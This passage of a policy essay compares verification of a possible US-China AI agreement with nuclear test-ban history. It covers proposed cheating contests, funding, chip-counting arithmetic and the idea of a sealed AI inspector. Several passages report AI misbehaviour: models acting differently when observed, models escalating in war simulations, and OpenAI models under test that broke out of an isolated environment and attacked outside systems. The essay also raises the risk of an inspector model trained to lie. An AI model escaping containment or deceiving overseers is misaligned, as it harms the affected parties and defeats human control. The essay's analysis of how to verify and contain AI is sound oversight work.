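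In the cheating contest, each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and run real work on it. The teams would sign mock agreements, install verification devices and then win money by breaking an agreement unnoticed or by proving that another team had broken one. This is the most promising part of the plan because it would test ways of cheating before an agreement is made. The United States did not test decoupling with a nuclear device until 1966, seven years after Latter proposed it, and in the meantime both sides of the test-ban debate could choose whichever estimate of its effect they liked.

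Vela is only partly comparable to the institute's proposals. The institute describes it as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty, but Vela began four years before the treaty, and much of its money went into studying underground tests, which the treaty allowed. Vela also built sensors that the United States could mostly run without Soviet permission. Among the institute's proposals, only the intelligence work could similarly be done mostly without Chinese permission. Network taps and re-running computations would require equipment inside Chinese data centres, and Chinese engineers would have to trust it.

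The Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, is therefore a closer precedent. The Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades working out how countries could share seismic data, is another. A programme of this kind needs partners, but few exist at present. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants at a verification workshop in Berkeley found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. The Institute for Progress suggests using the new dialogue to discuss which technologies each side would accept.

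### What has money behind it

The consortium, the testbeds, the prizes and the verifiable data centre all appear to have been unfunded proposals in early December 2026, though some smaller projects were running. Amodo was building a pilot system that records traffic and re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was operating a testbed of servers with Nvidia H100 chips. A government had funded a "red team", a group that tries to defeat the equipment. It controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more credible than a company's own.

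Private organisations have mostly paid for meetings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, initiated the Berkeley workshop, where about 40 people met for two days. They largely agreed on a first design that combines add-on devices with an isolated cluster of computers, similar to the network-tap system described earlier. Engineers could build small demonstrations from parts already on sale. On 17 May 2026 the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a meeting for more than 100 people. A picture in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) includes the logo of Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which suggests that it gave support.

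*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a programme funded by the American research agency DARPA. It is meant to combine machine learning with logical reasoning so that engineers can prove more about what an AI component will do. This could one day help verify an agreement, but DARPA presented CLARA as research on reliable components for defence and commerce, not on treaties.

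The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, and calls that estimate optimistic. More people attended FAR.AI's meeting, possibly because it also covered ordinary assurance of AI systems. AI verification in 2026 is closer in scale to seismology before Vela than to Vela itself, which soon spent tens of millions of dollars a year.

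### Five years of talks at the pace of AI

The test-ban talks lasted about five years, from the Conference of Experts in July 1958 to the treaty of August 1963. One measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can usually complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both gave a doubling time of roughly four months. Five years at that rate is

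$$\frac{60 \text{ months}}{4 \text{ months}} = 15 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2^{15} = 32{,}768.$$

If a model could handle one-hour tasks when talks began, its successors would handle tasks of nearly 33,000 hours, about 16 years of full-time work, by the time the talks ended.

This calculation illustrates speed and is not a forecast. A small change in the rate makes a large difference over five years. The Institute for Progress uses a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks, which gives fewer than nine doublings, or about a 380-fold increase from one-hour tasks to about ten weeks of work. Nobody knows whether either trend can last that long, and no test includes 16-year tasks. The length of task a model can complete is also an imperfect guide to the harm it could do. The test-ban talks took five years partly because of a spy plane incident and a failed summit, so other negotiations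 could take more or less time.

The example shows one way the seismologists had an easier job. A 5 kt explosion in a given rock made the same signal in 1963 as in 1958, so every improvement in the instruments remained useful. AI verification researchers may find that the system they learned to monitor is obsolete before diplomats agree on a text.

### Would better tools bring an agreement closer?

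Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a hypothetical US-Chinese agreement to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To confirm the size of a run, monitors might ask for data on chips and network traffic. This data could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, and future AI systems might extract more information from the stored records. The monitored government would therefore restrict the data. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter proof, which would require more data.

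He proposes letting the inspected side audit what monitors collect and keep, and having a panel trusted by both governments test claims about evasion. He concedes that this would slow the cycle but not end it.

The test-ban history supports much of his argument, since American demands for inspections fell more slowly than the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests. But measurement sometimes helps settle a political dispute, as the Joint Verification Experiment did in the quarrel over the yields of Soviet tests. Participants in the Berkeley workshop also disagreed about how much ready-made tools would change leaders' minds. The doubters thought governments currently see more reward than risk in accelerating AI.

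### Would a rival cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, expect China to sign an agreement and break it. In their view, American law would hold American companies to the terms, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* compares the violations they expect to Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and to Soviet conduct in the Cold War.

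The argument that one side would cheat and the other could not is much stronger against an unverified treaty than against research on verification, because the honest side has the most to gain from verification. The Soviet Union cheated under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but destroyed its banned missiles under the INF Treaty, which had them. The Treaty of Versailles is a better example for the argument, because the other governments knew about the German violations and did not act, and better detection cannot make governments respond.

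Dodge and Hochberg also say that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. But the Soviet Union refused a missile freeze while it was behind and accepted one only after it had caught up. China might find a cap on computing power equally unattractive if it actually obeyed it. The Institute for Progress wants to prepare verification and also to increase the American advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. It expects a larger lead to give the United States more leverage, but that lead might also give China less reason to sign.

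Dodge and Hochberg propose denying China and its partners chips, manufacturing tools and access to cloud computing, rather than negotiating a treaty. They list cases of smuggling and rented access that evade the existing controls. To enforce stricter controls, officials would have to know where chips are and who is using them, so they would need many of the same tools as treaty inspectors.

### Software, private companies and fast spread

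Missiles give off signals that outsiders can measure. INF inspectors, for example, could use neutron detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or refuse an improper order. In one set of simulations it describes, researchers put five language models in charge of imaginary countries, and all five escalated to a statistically significant degree. Models can also behave differently when observed. These findings are a serious problem for any rule about how military AI behaves, but they matter less for a limit on computing power, because chips, buildings and power lines are physical objects.

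Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments owned nuclear weapons. Fist thinks this difference can help verification because so few companies are involved. By his estimate, Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those, and large American cloud companies use about 70 per cent. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could start by verifying each other.

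Lifland (2026) proposes a similar first step in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how much computing power they devote to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. He argues that almost any restriction milder than switching off the chips needs this step, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

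This concentration helps less with China, which is developing its own chips. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy under licence. American export controls probably give those companies another reason to use domestic chips, which would not appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records.

Fist also has an answer to the worry that chips are already too widespread to count. There are about 20 million AI chips in the world, and he estimates that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that they are where they should be. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. If each inspection covers one chip chosen at random, the calculation works like this:

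$$\frac{-\ln(1-0.9)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00023, \qquad 0.00023 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 4{,}600.$$

Inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of noticing if about 4,600 registered chips had disappeared. They would probably miss the disappearance of a few hundred, and they could not notice chips that had never been registered.

A few hundred chips may be able to train a more capable model each year. The Institute for Progress says that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, much faster than the yearly doubling in the earlier example of a hidden training run. Counting chips would slow the spread of a given capability, but could not keep it scarce for long.

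### Choosing what to limit too early

An early agreement might also limit the wrong thing. Daley notes that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing power when it answers questions, so a cap on training could miss important progress. The superpowers had this problem in 1972, when they froze the number of missile launchers just as the number of warheads per missile became more important.

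Egan replies that engineers can develop many tools before anyone decides what to govern, which is partly true. Amodo's engineers say that some of their tools would suit several rules while others fit only one claim, such as that a group of chips does no training. They have asked companies and governments which claims matter most. Someone therefore has to choose early, but a mistaken research project does much less damage than a mistaken treaty. Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favouring measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless.

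### Could AI shorten the lag?

AI might help people to verify limits on AI, most obviously by searching satellite images for undeclared data centres. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes COSMIC, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm launched in April 2026 to build an AI system that answers analysts' questions from commercial images and location data. The programme had no results to judge at its launch.

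Finding flaws in software is further along. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Engineers could use such a model to attack the software in a network tap before a rival does, but the rival could use one too. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to have a model of similar ability by the end of 2026. Finding a thousand flaws also does not prove that none are left. Having AI rewrite large amounts of critical software in safer programming languages is still only a proposal.

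The most ambitious proposal is to use an AI model as an inspector. Both governments would agree on the model and let it examine secret records in a sealed facility. It could report only whether the records' owner had kept the agreement, and its memory would then be wiped. This could ease the old fear that inspectors are spies. The Institute for Progress considers the technology immature.

Each government would need to be sure that the other had not trained the AI inspector to lie or to smuggle out secrets. Each would also need to trust the model not to misbehave on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Any plan to seal a capable model inside a rival's data centre has to allow for the risk of a similar escape.

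AI could speed up verification research more generally. The institute cites Anthropic's own test on one open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a similar time. Even if AI did as well at designing verification devices, companies would still have to manufacture and install them, and governments would have to let specialists try to break them. Egan thinks that making the devices secure against a state will take well over a year. Meanwhile, the same AI systems would be speeding up the research that an agreement might be meant to slow.
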